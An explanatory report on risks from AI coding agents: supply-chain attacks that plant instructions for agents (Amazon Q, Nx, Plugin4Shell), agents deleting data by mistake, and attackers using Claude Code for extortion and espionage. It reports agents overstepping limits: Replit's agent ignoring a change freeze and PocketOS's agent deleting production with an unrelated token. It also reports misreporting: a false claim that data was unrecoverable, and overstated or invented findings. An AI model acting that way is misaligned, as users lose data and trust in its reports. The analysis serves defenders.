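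News reports put the extension's installations at more than 950,000, but that figure covers all versions, and AWS didn't say how many people had received version 1.84.0. The instruction also needed the command-line agent, which some recipients wouldn't have had. AWS found that the code had made no changes to any service or customer environment. The company replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. Tenable advises removing every remaining copy of 1.84.0.

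An editor extension already runs with the user's rights, so the intruder could have written ordinary code to delete the files. Instead, the intruder stated the aim in English and left the agent to find each victim's files and cloud account. This made the result less certain, since a model might refuse or misinterpret the instructions. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that the same access would have allowed much more damage, which is believable, because ordinary code in the extension would not have depended on the agent following instructions.

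### Altered Nx packages and a search for secrets

A month later another attacker put instructions for agents into the build tool Nx, and this time the code ran. Nx works out which parts of a large software project need rebuilding and testing after a change. Programmers download it more than four million times a week from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages.

On the evening of 26 August 2025, US Eastern time, the attacker published eight altered versions of Nx and altered versions of several of its add-ons. The Nx team's security advisory traces the theft of the team's npm publishing token to an automated GitHub job that treated the title of a pull request as part of a command. A user alerted the team on GitHub after about two hours. npm removed the altered versions a little over four hours after the first appeared.

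Installing one of them started a setup program that collected credentials, including GitHub and npm tokens. The program also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q's command-line agent. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts turned off and asked it to list files that might hold secrets, such as private keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It then posted the collected data in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also altered the shell's start-up files so that opening a terminal would shut down the computer.

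Nobody knows how many machines downloaded the altered versions. Most of the weekly downloads fell outside those four hours, and many came from automated build servers. But some people were exposed without choosing to update anything, because the Nx extension for VS Code could fetch and run the newest release to check its version number when they opened the editor that evening.

The security company Wiz counted about 1,700 users whose secrets leaked in the first stage. GitHub took down the public repositories the next morning, but other people had already had hours to copy them. Over the following days, attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from about 480 accounts.

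The Nx team replaced its credentials, fixed the faulty job and the extension, and moved to a publishing system that doesn't use long-lived tokens. These changes couldn't protect secrets that had already leaked, so each victim had to replace every exposed credential. Some evidently hadn't done so when the attackers began making private repositories public.

The attacker used the agent as a search tool. A conventional script looks for secrets in the places its author thought of, while a model can judge from a file's name and location whether it might matter. The search also ran through a program that the victim had installed and trusted, which may have looked less suspicious to security software. But some agents refused the request, and many victims had no agent for the attacker's script to use. The script took GitHub tokens without using a model, and those tokens gave access to the private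 repositories. Wiz's totals do not separate what the agents found from what the script found, so the agents' share of the damage is uncertain and may have been small.

The permission prompt offered no protection because the attacker, not the user, started the agent and chose its settings. A company that had disabled the option to run the agent without permission prompts for its staff might have blocked the search, but not the script.

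In 2026, an attacker tried the same approach in a campaign that Pillar Security described. The attacker stole marketplace credentials from Aqua Security, the maker of the security scanner Trivy, and used them to publish a malicious VS Code extension. The extension silently started five different agents with the fewest possible restrictions and asked them to collect and send out credentials. Earlier in the campaign, the attacker had planted hostile instructions for a copy of Claude Code that reviewed changes to another project, but the agent recognised and refused them within 82 seconds. Models can therefore stop some attacks of this kind, but a victim with several agents on one laptop needs all of them to refuse.

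### Plugin4Shell and the reviewed version

Plugin4Shell concerns how coding agents install their own plugins. A plugin can bundle scripts, MCP servers and skills (written instructions for particular jobs). Users find plugins through a marketplace, a catalogue that lists where to download each one, often a Git repository.

A plugin's owner could change it after a marketplace has reviewed it. To prevent this, the catalogue can pin the plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one exact version of the code. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that GitHub's documentation presented a pinned Copilot plugin as unaffected by later changes in its repository.

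AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not enforce the pin. All four asked Git for the pinned version, but none checked that they had received it. Git sometimes has to choose between two things with the same name, and whoever controlled the plugin's repository could influence that choice. The agent would then install unreviewed code and report that it had installed the reviewed version. Agents can prevent this by comparing the fingerprint of the code they receive with the pinned one and stopping if they differ. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes this as a one-line fix.

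The attacker had to control the plugin's repository, by having written the plugin, stolen the maintainer's account or acquired the project. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a plugin that had passed review could turn malicious at its next update without any action by the user.

The "millions of agents affected" in AIR Security's headline reflects how many people use the four products, not how many had a plugin an attacker could replace. The main version of the attack worked only for plugins on hosts other than GitHub, such as Bitbucket or a company's own Git server, because GitHub doesn't allow the kind of name it needed. Sakis points out this major limit, and AIR Security acknowledges it. All four agents' makers allow such hosts, and GitHub's rule did not block a variant of the flaw in Gemini CLI. AIR Security also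 had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says in its disclosure that customers of these products were safe.

However, an attacker could plausibly gain control of a repository, which is the attack's main requirement. AIR Security says its test skill spread to more than 26,000 agents in earlier research. It also reports that someone could take over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use on 134,000 agents. These figures are the company's own and concern skills in general, not the Plugin4Shell flaw. There was no known attack using the flaw by 21 September.

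### Patch status since the disclosure

AIR Security's researchers found the flaw in May 2026 and reported it to all four companies in June, which gave the companies about three months before publication. Digital Matters compared the researchers' account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September and published the results on 6 October:

| Agent | Status | What the vendor told users |
|---|---|---|
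| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes didn't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR Security confirmed it on 12 August | One line in the list of changes |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | GitHub said that its site blocks the names involved |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it | Google has moved most users to a successor, Antigravity CLI |

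Most Claude Code and Codex users probably had the fix before the disclosure, because both programs update themselves. Users who had frozen an old version were worse off, particularly on Claude Code. Its release notes for version 2.1.179 covered dropped connections, scrolling and plugin loading speed, and gave users no reason to update urgently. As of 18 September, the flaw had no number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and none of the four companies had published an advisory. Many companies rely on CVE listings and advisories to decide what to update.

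GitHub's answer is accurate for plugins hosted on GitHub, but Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere, and the answer doesn't fix the problem for those. In November GitHub introduced a setting that lets administrators require all Copilot skills, MCP servers and similar additions to arrive as plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. A company that uses the setting has fewer sources to watch. But the setting doesn't verify that the installed code matches the pin. Copilot was not known to make that check, and the company would depend on it more heavily once every addition arrived as a plugin.

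Users of Copilot and Gemini CLI can reduce the risk by checking where their plugins are hosted. Sakis also recommends turning off automatic plugin updates. A manual update can still install the wrong code, but the user at least knows that an update is happening. Sakis advises Gemini CLI users to replace the tool.

### Familiar package risks, only faster?

A sceptic might reply that these are the same risks programmers have always taken with packages, and that agents only speed them up. One way to test this is to remove the agent from each case:

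| Case | Exposure | Confirmed harm | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Users of version 1.84.0, number unpublished | None | The extension could have deleted files with ordinary code |
| Nx, August 2025 | Anyone who installed an altered version within about four hours | Secrets of about 1,700 users; more than 6,700 private repositories | The script would still have stolen tokens |
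| Plugin4Shell, September 2026 | Users of certain plugins, number unknown | None known | There would be no agent plugins to replace |

The reply is convincing about how the attackers got in. A misused access token and a faulty build job are ordinary security failures, and they would have been just as serious in a product with no AI. Even Plugin4Shell repeats an old problem. For years, npm has been able to compare a downloaded package with a recorded fingerprint and reject it if the two differ, but the agents' makers left that check out of their new installation system.

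AIR Security calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is true only under a narrow definition. The Amazon Q incident happened fourteen months earlier. A month before the Plugin4Shell disclosure, Red Hat (2026) noted that PromptArmor researchers had demonstrated an attack through a malicious Claude Code plugin.

The agent made the Nx attack more flexible but not faster, because the script could copy a token at once, while a model needed time to search a disk. The Amazon Q instruction never reached the agent, so the agent did not speed up that attack either.

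Agents speed up installation. The shop's agent, for example, chose and installed a time-zone package in the middle of another job. A programmer who has turned off the approval prompts may never see the package's name, and installing more packages with less attention makes it more likely that a tampered release gets in. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out the altered Nx versions, but not the altered Amazon Q extension, which was available for about six days. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes.

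A plugin can do harm through its written instructions alone, a risk with no close equivalent in ordinary packages. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) summarises an August 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues, who tested 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded 95.5 to 96.1 percent of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6 to 74.0 percent of the time on Qwen Code. These rates apply once a malicious skill reaches the agent, so they don't show how common such skills are. But they suggest that reviewers need to read a plugin's prose as carefully as its code, since a scanner built to recognise malicious programs may miss harmful instructions written in English.

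Agreeing to install a plugin also permits more than it appears to. Red Hat describes how a skill in a Claude Code plugin can invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. The user agrees once, at installation, and none of these parts runs in a sandbox. Ordinary packages also bring in code their users never see, but a plugin can direct an agent that may already be signed in to the user's other services. The plugin's instructions can also influence later tasks unrelated to the reason for installing it.

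Plugins are also becoming easier to move between agents. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, the maker of Cursor and the hosting company Vercel published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for skills and MCP settings. Daniel Vaughan treats it as part of the same security problem. A shared format could let a malicious plugin work in several products, but it could also make it possible to protect them all with one good checking tool.

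In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) recommends treating an agent as untrusted code that an adversary may be able to steer. The practical steps that follow, running the agent in a container and keeping valuable credentials out of it, are mostly old advice. With that setup, the altered Nx package would have found little to steal, whether or not it used a model to search, though a malicious plugin could still alter the shop's own code.

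## Files and databases deleted by mistake

An agent can also destroy data when nobody is attacking it. The best-known early case, in July 2025, involved Replit, whose customers build and run software through a web browser. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who work in business software, had spent about nine days building an application with Replit's agent. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies.

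The agent wrote that its database queries had returned nothing and that it had panicked. It also falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and recovered the records. The false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if he had believed it and started over.

The agent could do this damage because it worked directly on the live application's database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began giving applications a separate database for development. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included the case in its 2026 list for agents. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* points out that such cases are exceptions in the list, which otherwise deals with harm caused by attackers.

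### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes before customers see them. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and a single request deleted them in nine seconds.

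Later accounts disagree about which token the agent used to make the request, but Crane's statement settles the point. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains (customers' own web addresses) with Railway's command-line program, and the agent found it in a file unrelated to its job. Crane hadn't known that the token could also delete storage. Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, describes it as a token with access to the whole account. This is consistent with Crane's statement, because Abdelwahab is describing what the token could do, not why it was created.

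Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whose fault that was. Crane complains that Railway offers no way to limit a token to an operation, an environment or a resource. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens did exist, down to one environment in one project, but admits that Railway's set-up process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Each seems partly right, because Railway's ordinary tokens differ in where they work, but none, as Abdelwahab describes them, is limited to one kind of action. A token for changing live domains presumably had to work on the live system, so even a narrower one might have been able to delete the live volume.

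Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published the answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some of them came from the chatbot. This is sound advice, because a model answers such a question by writing a plausible account of the conversation so far, so the answer is decent evidence of what the agent did but poor evidence of why.

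One of the rules that the agent said it had broken didn't strictly apply. The rule forbade destructive Git commands that the user hadn't asked for, but the agent had sent a request to a hosting company. Crane concludes, like Soldani, that instructions to a model are only advice, and wants the services that the model uses to enforce the limits.

At first, Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) wrote a month later in *Agent-Inflicted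 Damage* that PocketOS had permanently lost some recent data, but Railway's account is closer to the event and Crane's announcement supports it.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". A volume deleted through Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but a deletion request sent directly to Railway's servers took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to direct requests and to the deletion of backups.

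Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent using it can't "go rogue". This claim is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target. The 48-hour delay is a more convincing remedy because it works regardless of why the agent acted.

### Deletions in the wrong folder

On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the AI investor and startup founder Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on a Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer was using Codex for a cleanup task in a highly autonomous setting called Ultra. A second agent, which Codex had started to review the work, got the value of a variable wrong and began deleting the home folder, which holds a user's documents, photographs and settings.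 Shumer stopped it after it had erased most of the files.

On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's engineering lead for Codex, said that OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions mostly happened with full access turned on and no sandbox (Willison, 2026). He explained that the model would try to point the HOME variable, which holds the location of the home folder, to a temporary folder, and then delete the real home folder by mistake. This kind of error is easy to make on a command line because a change to a variable normally lasts only as long as the shell that made it, so a cleanup command run in a new shell would use the old value.

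Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI added that it happened extremely rarely but shouldn't happen at all, even without a sandbox. The company promised extra safeguards and documentation to steer users towards safer settings. The Decoder described two developers' lost files as irreversibly deleted.

Before these incidents, OpenAI had warned in GPT-5.6's system card, the document on risks and test results that accompanies a model, that the model might take destructive actions instead of asking the user, and that instructions to be especially persistent made this worse. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that OpenAI's tests also found the model slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected data alone, though serious failures were uncommon. The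 warning was about a model choosing drastic methods, so a user who had read it might still not have expected the mistake Sottiaux describes, in which the model ran an ordinary cleanup on the wrong folder.

Users of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, had also reported losses. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user described losing about 240 gigabytes of downloads, game files and source code after asking the agent to move some code from one drive to another.

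In August OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables for temporary work, trained the models further against destructive behaviour and strengthened automatic checks on deletions, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

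Users of Claude Code had similar accidents. In early August a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup, and the agent deleted the user's whole Windows profile, the equivalent of a home folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* attributes the error to the agent's use of a Unix-style shell on Windows, where the same folder has both a Unix-style name and a Windows name. When the agent saw the unfamiliar name, it mistook the folder for a backup it had put in the wrong place and deleted it.

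The agent wrote afterwards, "Sorry, typo." The user called it "simultaneously the funniest and most painful AI moment I've had". The post describes the loss of an entire drive, but the command named only the user's profile. For the owner, that may be just as great a loss, since Windows can be reinstalled. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* covers a separate accident that also involved a confused variable. It happened after Anthropic's software had switched the session to the model Opus 4.8.

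In the September case, a developer had asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing old stock-options prices. Most of the work went well, but the agent also had to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the junctions as real folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those files.

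TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that the deletion allegedly took 103 seconds. It also damaged the project's Git records so badly that the developer couldn't recover the files' history, and there was no copy on another machine. The agent apologised, and the headline of *I broke something* (Fadilpašić, 2026) comes from its admission. Other programmers on Reddit were less sympathetic and mostly asked why the developer had no remote backup.

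### Location, credential and request

These accidents look alike from the outside, but the agents went wrong in different ways:

| Case | Misread a location | Misused a credential | Went beyond the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No sign of it | No | Yes, the user had forbidden changes |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes, it took live storage for staging | Yes, it used a token made for domains | Yes, nobody had asked for a deletion |
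| Codex, July 2026 | Yes, it took the home folder for a temporary one | No | No, the task was a cleanup |
| Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | Yes, it took the profile for a stray backup | No | Partly, the user had asked only for a backup |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Yes, it took links for real folders | No | Probably not, since a rebuild usually involves deleting |

Mistakes about location are the hardest for a permission prompt to catch. Suppose the shop's agent asks to remove the temporary folder it made for a test. The programmer will probably agree, because the request is reasonable. If the command refers to the folder through a variable, the prompt may show only the variable's name, and the programmer would have to work out its current value to see that the command points to the wrong folder. A model that followed instructions more closely wouldn't help much either, because in the Codex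 and September cases the agent was trying to do what the user wanted.

A sandbox that limits writing to the project folder deals with this better, because it blocks a deletion aimed at the home folder even if the agent has the location wrong. But if a programmer starts the agent in the home folder, that becomes the project folder, and the sandbox allows deletions there. In the September case, a sandbox would have saved the live files only if they were outside the area where the agent could write.

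A sandbox would have protected PocketOS less, because nothing was deleted on Crane's own disk. The agent read a token, which the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex normally allow, and sent one request over the network. A list of approved sites would have blocked that request, unless PocketOS had approved Railway for its ordinary work. It is safer to keep powerful tokens off the machine or, where the service allows it, to use tokens that can't delete anything.

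Agents sometimes do more than the user asked, which is closer to the usual picture of an agent out of control and doesn't always involve deletion. Halamish and Tokarev describe a user who asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position. The agent moved about 1,446 USDT, a currency that tracks the dollar, into another of the user's trading accounts. In November 2026 the Codex user lasertiger complained in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that the agent, when asked for a restart, had broken the software that starts a Linux system's services and destroyed containers, at a cost of more than $10,000. A confirmation prompt has a fair chance of preventing this kind of error, because a user who asked for a restart can see that it shouldn't involve a deletion. The users in the Codex and PocketOS cases got no such prompt.

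### Why a mistake becomes a loss

The September agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. A developer who stopped it within ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,000. Nobody could have interrupted the PocketOS deletion, because it was a single request that Railway carried out immediately. Shumer did intervene, but most of the files were already gone.

People make the same mistakes, and their deletion commands run just as fast, but they are usually looking at the screen when the command runs. An agent may delete files late in a long session, while the user is away. In one report that Halamish and Tokarev cite, a user left Claude Code alone for about 40 minutes and returned to find large parts of the Windows drive deleted. Abdelwahab adds that people who notice a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse.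 The Railway post includes no data to support this, but the Opus 5 case is consistent with it, because the agent was trying to correct an error that it thought it had made.

A graphical file manager normally moves deleted files to a trash folder, where they stay until somebody empties it. The usual shell commands for deleting files skip the trash. Recovery software can sometimes retrieve the data, but modern solid-state drives often erase it soon after deletion.

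The user permanently loses the work done since the last copy that the same mistake couldn't affect. For a weekend, PocketOS seemed to have lost three months of data because its more recent backups were in the volume that the agent deleted. The September developer had the project's history in Git but hadn't pushed it to another machine, so the same mistake could affect that copy too.

In the cases that ended well, a copy of the data survived the agent's command. Replit could roll its database back, and Railway had off-site backups for disasters such as a fire in a data centre. Users of both services got their data back, although neither company had prevented the mistake.

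Recovering deleted data doesn't undo all the harm. Crane's customers had to run their businesses by hand one Saturday. After Crane restored the old backup, some newer customers no longer had accounts at PocketOS, but the payment system kept billing them.

### What the evidence is worth

Most of these accounts began as posts by the people who lost the data. They know what disappeared but may not know which command deleted it, and they have some reason to play down a missing backup or a risky setting. OpenAI confirmed the cause of the home-folder deletions and Railway confirmed the main events at PocketOS, so those two cases are much better supported than the Opus 5 deletion, the September deletion or the November complaint about a restart.

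News coverage publicizes these incidents, but it often adds little checking and sometimes introduces errors. SC Media UK's report relies on TechRadar, which drew on Reddit. Mallett (2026), reporting on PocketOS's troubles in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, mistakenly wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, another company's product.

The cases are hard to count because incident databases group them differently. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for Shumer's loss and for a software engineer's production database, which GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted the same month. The OECD's monitor combines several developers' losses in one entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Anyone who adds up entries from both will count some accidents twice.

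Halamish and Tokarev of Cyera, which sells data security to businesses, made the largest collection. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included both of those databases, the security press and discussion threads. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 verified cases that mattered to businesses, of which 188 had caused harm with no outside attacker.

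The collection includes 65 cases of deletion or destroyed code, the large majority caused by coding agents that ran without asking for confirmation. Its three main categories hold 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 rather than the reported total of 188. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the collection gives no explanation for the difference. It also covers incidents that didn't involve coding agents, such as robotaxis that froze in traffic and a customer-service system that left its database open to the public. The 65 deletions are the most useful figure here because what they have in common is fairly clear.

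METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR grades each case for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five cases involve both. Of the 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, 18 from METR's own tests of models' abilities, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

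METR counts only deliberate acts, so it would exclude a case where an agent deleted a home folder because it misread a variable. Cyera would include that case if it harmed a business. An agent that cheats in a METR test may harm no one, and Cyera would then leave it out. The two counts, 44 and 188, therefore can't be added together, and the smaller one doesn't cast doubt on the larger.

### The missing number of sessions

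None of these collections shows how often an agent deletes something by mistake. A failure rate needs two numbers, the accidents and the sessions in which an accident could have happened. Suppose D accidents are public, a share s of all accidents becomes public, and people have run N sessions. The rate is then

rate = D / (s × N)

Cyera's work gives a figure of about 65 publicly known deletions. Nobody outside the companies knows how many sessions there have been, and everyone can only guess what share of accidents become public. If one accident in ten became public and there were 100 million sessions, the rate would be 6.5 deletions per million sessions. If one in a thousand became public and there were 10 million sessions, the rate would be 6,500 per million, or about one session in 150. Both pairs of assumptions are invented, but neither is absurd, and the resulting rates differ by a factor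 of a thousand.

Some losses are probably much more likely to become public than others. Shumer's post drew 4.5 million views, but a student who loses a term's work may tell nobody, and a company may quietly restore its backup. Halamish and Tokarev think businesses report few of their data losses. This is plausible, although their employer benefits if readers believe the problem is larger than it appears.

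Trends are also hard to interpret without knowing how much agents are used. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If use grew tenfold while agents became half as likely to delete something by mistake, accidents would still grow fivefold, so the rise doesn't show whether agents are becoming safer or more dangerous.

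METR could have calculated a rate from its own tests, since the runs can be counted. Instead, it chose the incidents that seemed most interesting in a quick review of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, and it meant them as examples rather than a representative sample.

The developers can best supply the number. OpenAI presumably knows roughly how many Codex sessions ran with full access and no sandbox in July 2026. The home-folder deletions should be compared with that total, because including sandboxed sessions would understate the risk to users without a sandbox. Sottiaux mentioned a "handful of reports" but gave no such figure, which isn't enough to show that the deletions were extremely rare, although they may well have been.

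These cases can't show that Codex is safer than Claude Code, or that either is worse than a tired programmer, because there are no published failure rates for any of the three. They are more useful for deciding what to back up, and they show that the only copy of a project shouldn't be in a folder where an agent can delete files.

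## Coding agents used by attackers

Attackers also use coding agents themselves to target other people's systems, such as those of a hospital or a government office. These victims may never have installed an agent, whereas in the attacks described so far, the victim was the agent's user. The Nx attack combined the two approaches, because the attacker wrote the instructions but ran them through the victims' own agents.

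Most protections in coding agents are useless when the user is the attacker, who can approve the permission prompts and switch off the sandbox. The remaining safeguards are the model's refusals, the company's ability to notice the misuse and close the account, and the target's defences.

### Two campaigns with Claude Code

Anthropic described two campaigns in which attackers used Claude Code, the first in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) and the second in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

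| | Extortion, disclosed in August | Espionage, disclosed in November |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One criminal | A group that Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsored |
| Targets | At least 17 organisations | About 30 organisations |
| Confirmed intrusions | No total given | "A handful" |
| Model's share of the work | No figure given | 80 to 90 percent of tactical work |
| Human role | Set the aims and directed the operation | Chose targets and approved the main steps |
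| Model's errors | Not described | Overstated results and some invented data |
| Anthropic's response | Banned the accounts, developed new detection methods and shared technical evidence with partners | Banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and authorities, and expanded detection |

The victims in the August case included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, all attacked within about a month. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. He or she used Claude Code to help with the break-ins, then to analyse the victims' finances and suggest how much to demand. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic says in its summary that some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

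It is also unclear how many of the 17 organisations the criminal broke into. The full report says the operation "potentially" affected them, while Anthropic's shorter account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), says the criminal targeted them. Anthropic describes data stolen from a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution, so the criminal did break into some of them. But OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* calls all 17 "hacked parties".

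Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating it and banning accounts. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers had broken into some of them, including major technology companies and government agencies. If the "handful" of confirmed intrusions means about five, the attackers got into roughly one target in six.

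### Measuring the model's share

The figure of 80 to 90 percent was the most widely repeated part of the November report. Anthropic estimated it from the number, speed and pattern of requests. In the full report, the figure refers to "tactical" work, meaning the individual steps of an intrusion. In a web post with the same title, Anthropic (2025) made the broader claim that the model had performed 80 to 90 percent of the campaign.

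People made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to the web post. They picked the targets, decided when to move from examining a system to breaking into it, approved the use of stolen credentials and made the final choice of data to take. In one example from the full report, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and deciding whether the attack would go ahead. The person's share of the combined time was therefore between about 1 and 14 percent.

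The estimate also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had first built the software that organised the model's work, and that this was the hardest part. This preparation makes up a smaller share of the work each time attackers reuse the software. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each of 30 intrusion attempts took 100 hours of work, of which people did 15, and that the software took people another 1,000 hours to build. People would then have done about 36 percent of all the work, instead of 15 percent. If the attackers used the same software against 300 targets, the human share would fall to about 18 percent.

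Klein thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. This fits the estimate of 10 to 20 percent, which would be the work of one or two people on that team. But both estimates come from Anthropic, so one doesn't confirm the other.

The model's mistakes limited what the attackers could do without checking its work. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. For example, it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as secret. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but gave no error rate. A false report of a stolen password wastes a few minutes of an attacker's time but damages nothing the attacker owns, so in this respect errors do less harm to an attacker than to the shop's programmer.

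Anthropic's web post at first reported thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The first figure was too high by a factor of hundreds or more, though the corrected rate is still faster than a person can type.

The two reports also give different impressions of the August case. OODA Loop quotes Klein telling The Verge that Claude had been "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in that operation, which made the newer operation look like a larger advance. Both descriptions can be true if the model took part in every stage while a person directed it, but neither measures how much the model did on its own.

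### Objections to the November report

Security researchers complained most about the lack of technical evidence in Anthropic's public report. After an intrusion, investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. Other organisations can search their own records for these traces to check whether the same attackers have reached them (Murray, 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*). Anthropic's report included no such indicators, and the British researcher Kevin Beaumont concluded that it contained nothing defenders could act on.

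Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to release the indicators publicly. This answers part of the complaint, since some defenders could use the evidence and Anthropic had notified affected organisations. But it doesn't help companies without such agreements, and independent researchers still can't check Anthropic's account.

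Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign. But she wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the model's output was. Those details would help more than the indicators in judging the 80 to 90 percent figure, because a list of computer addresses can show that an attack happened but not who or what did the work.

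Beaumont also objected that the attackers had used familiar methods, for which defences already existed. Anthropic likewise reported that the tools were overwhelmingly open-source programs for security testing, but the two disagree about whether automating them is important. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises the sceptics' view that agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step tasks without people and weren't much more effective than hacking tools that had existed for decades.

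Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much better results from the models than everyone else, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. But Anthropic described frequent errors, constant human checking and only a handful of confirmed intrusions, which is close to what ordinary users of coding agents experienced at the time. Murray suggests that the errors may explain the low success rate. Agents can now finish much longer tasks, so doubts about their ability are less convincing than they were in November 2025.

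Others questioned the company's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator he was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture", or rules that favour their own companies. LeCun worked for a competitor, and neither remark addresses whether the intrusions took place. The report advertises how capable the product is, but customers also learn from it that the product helped someone break into government agencies.

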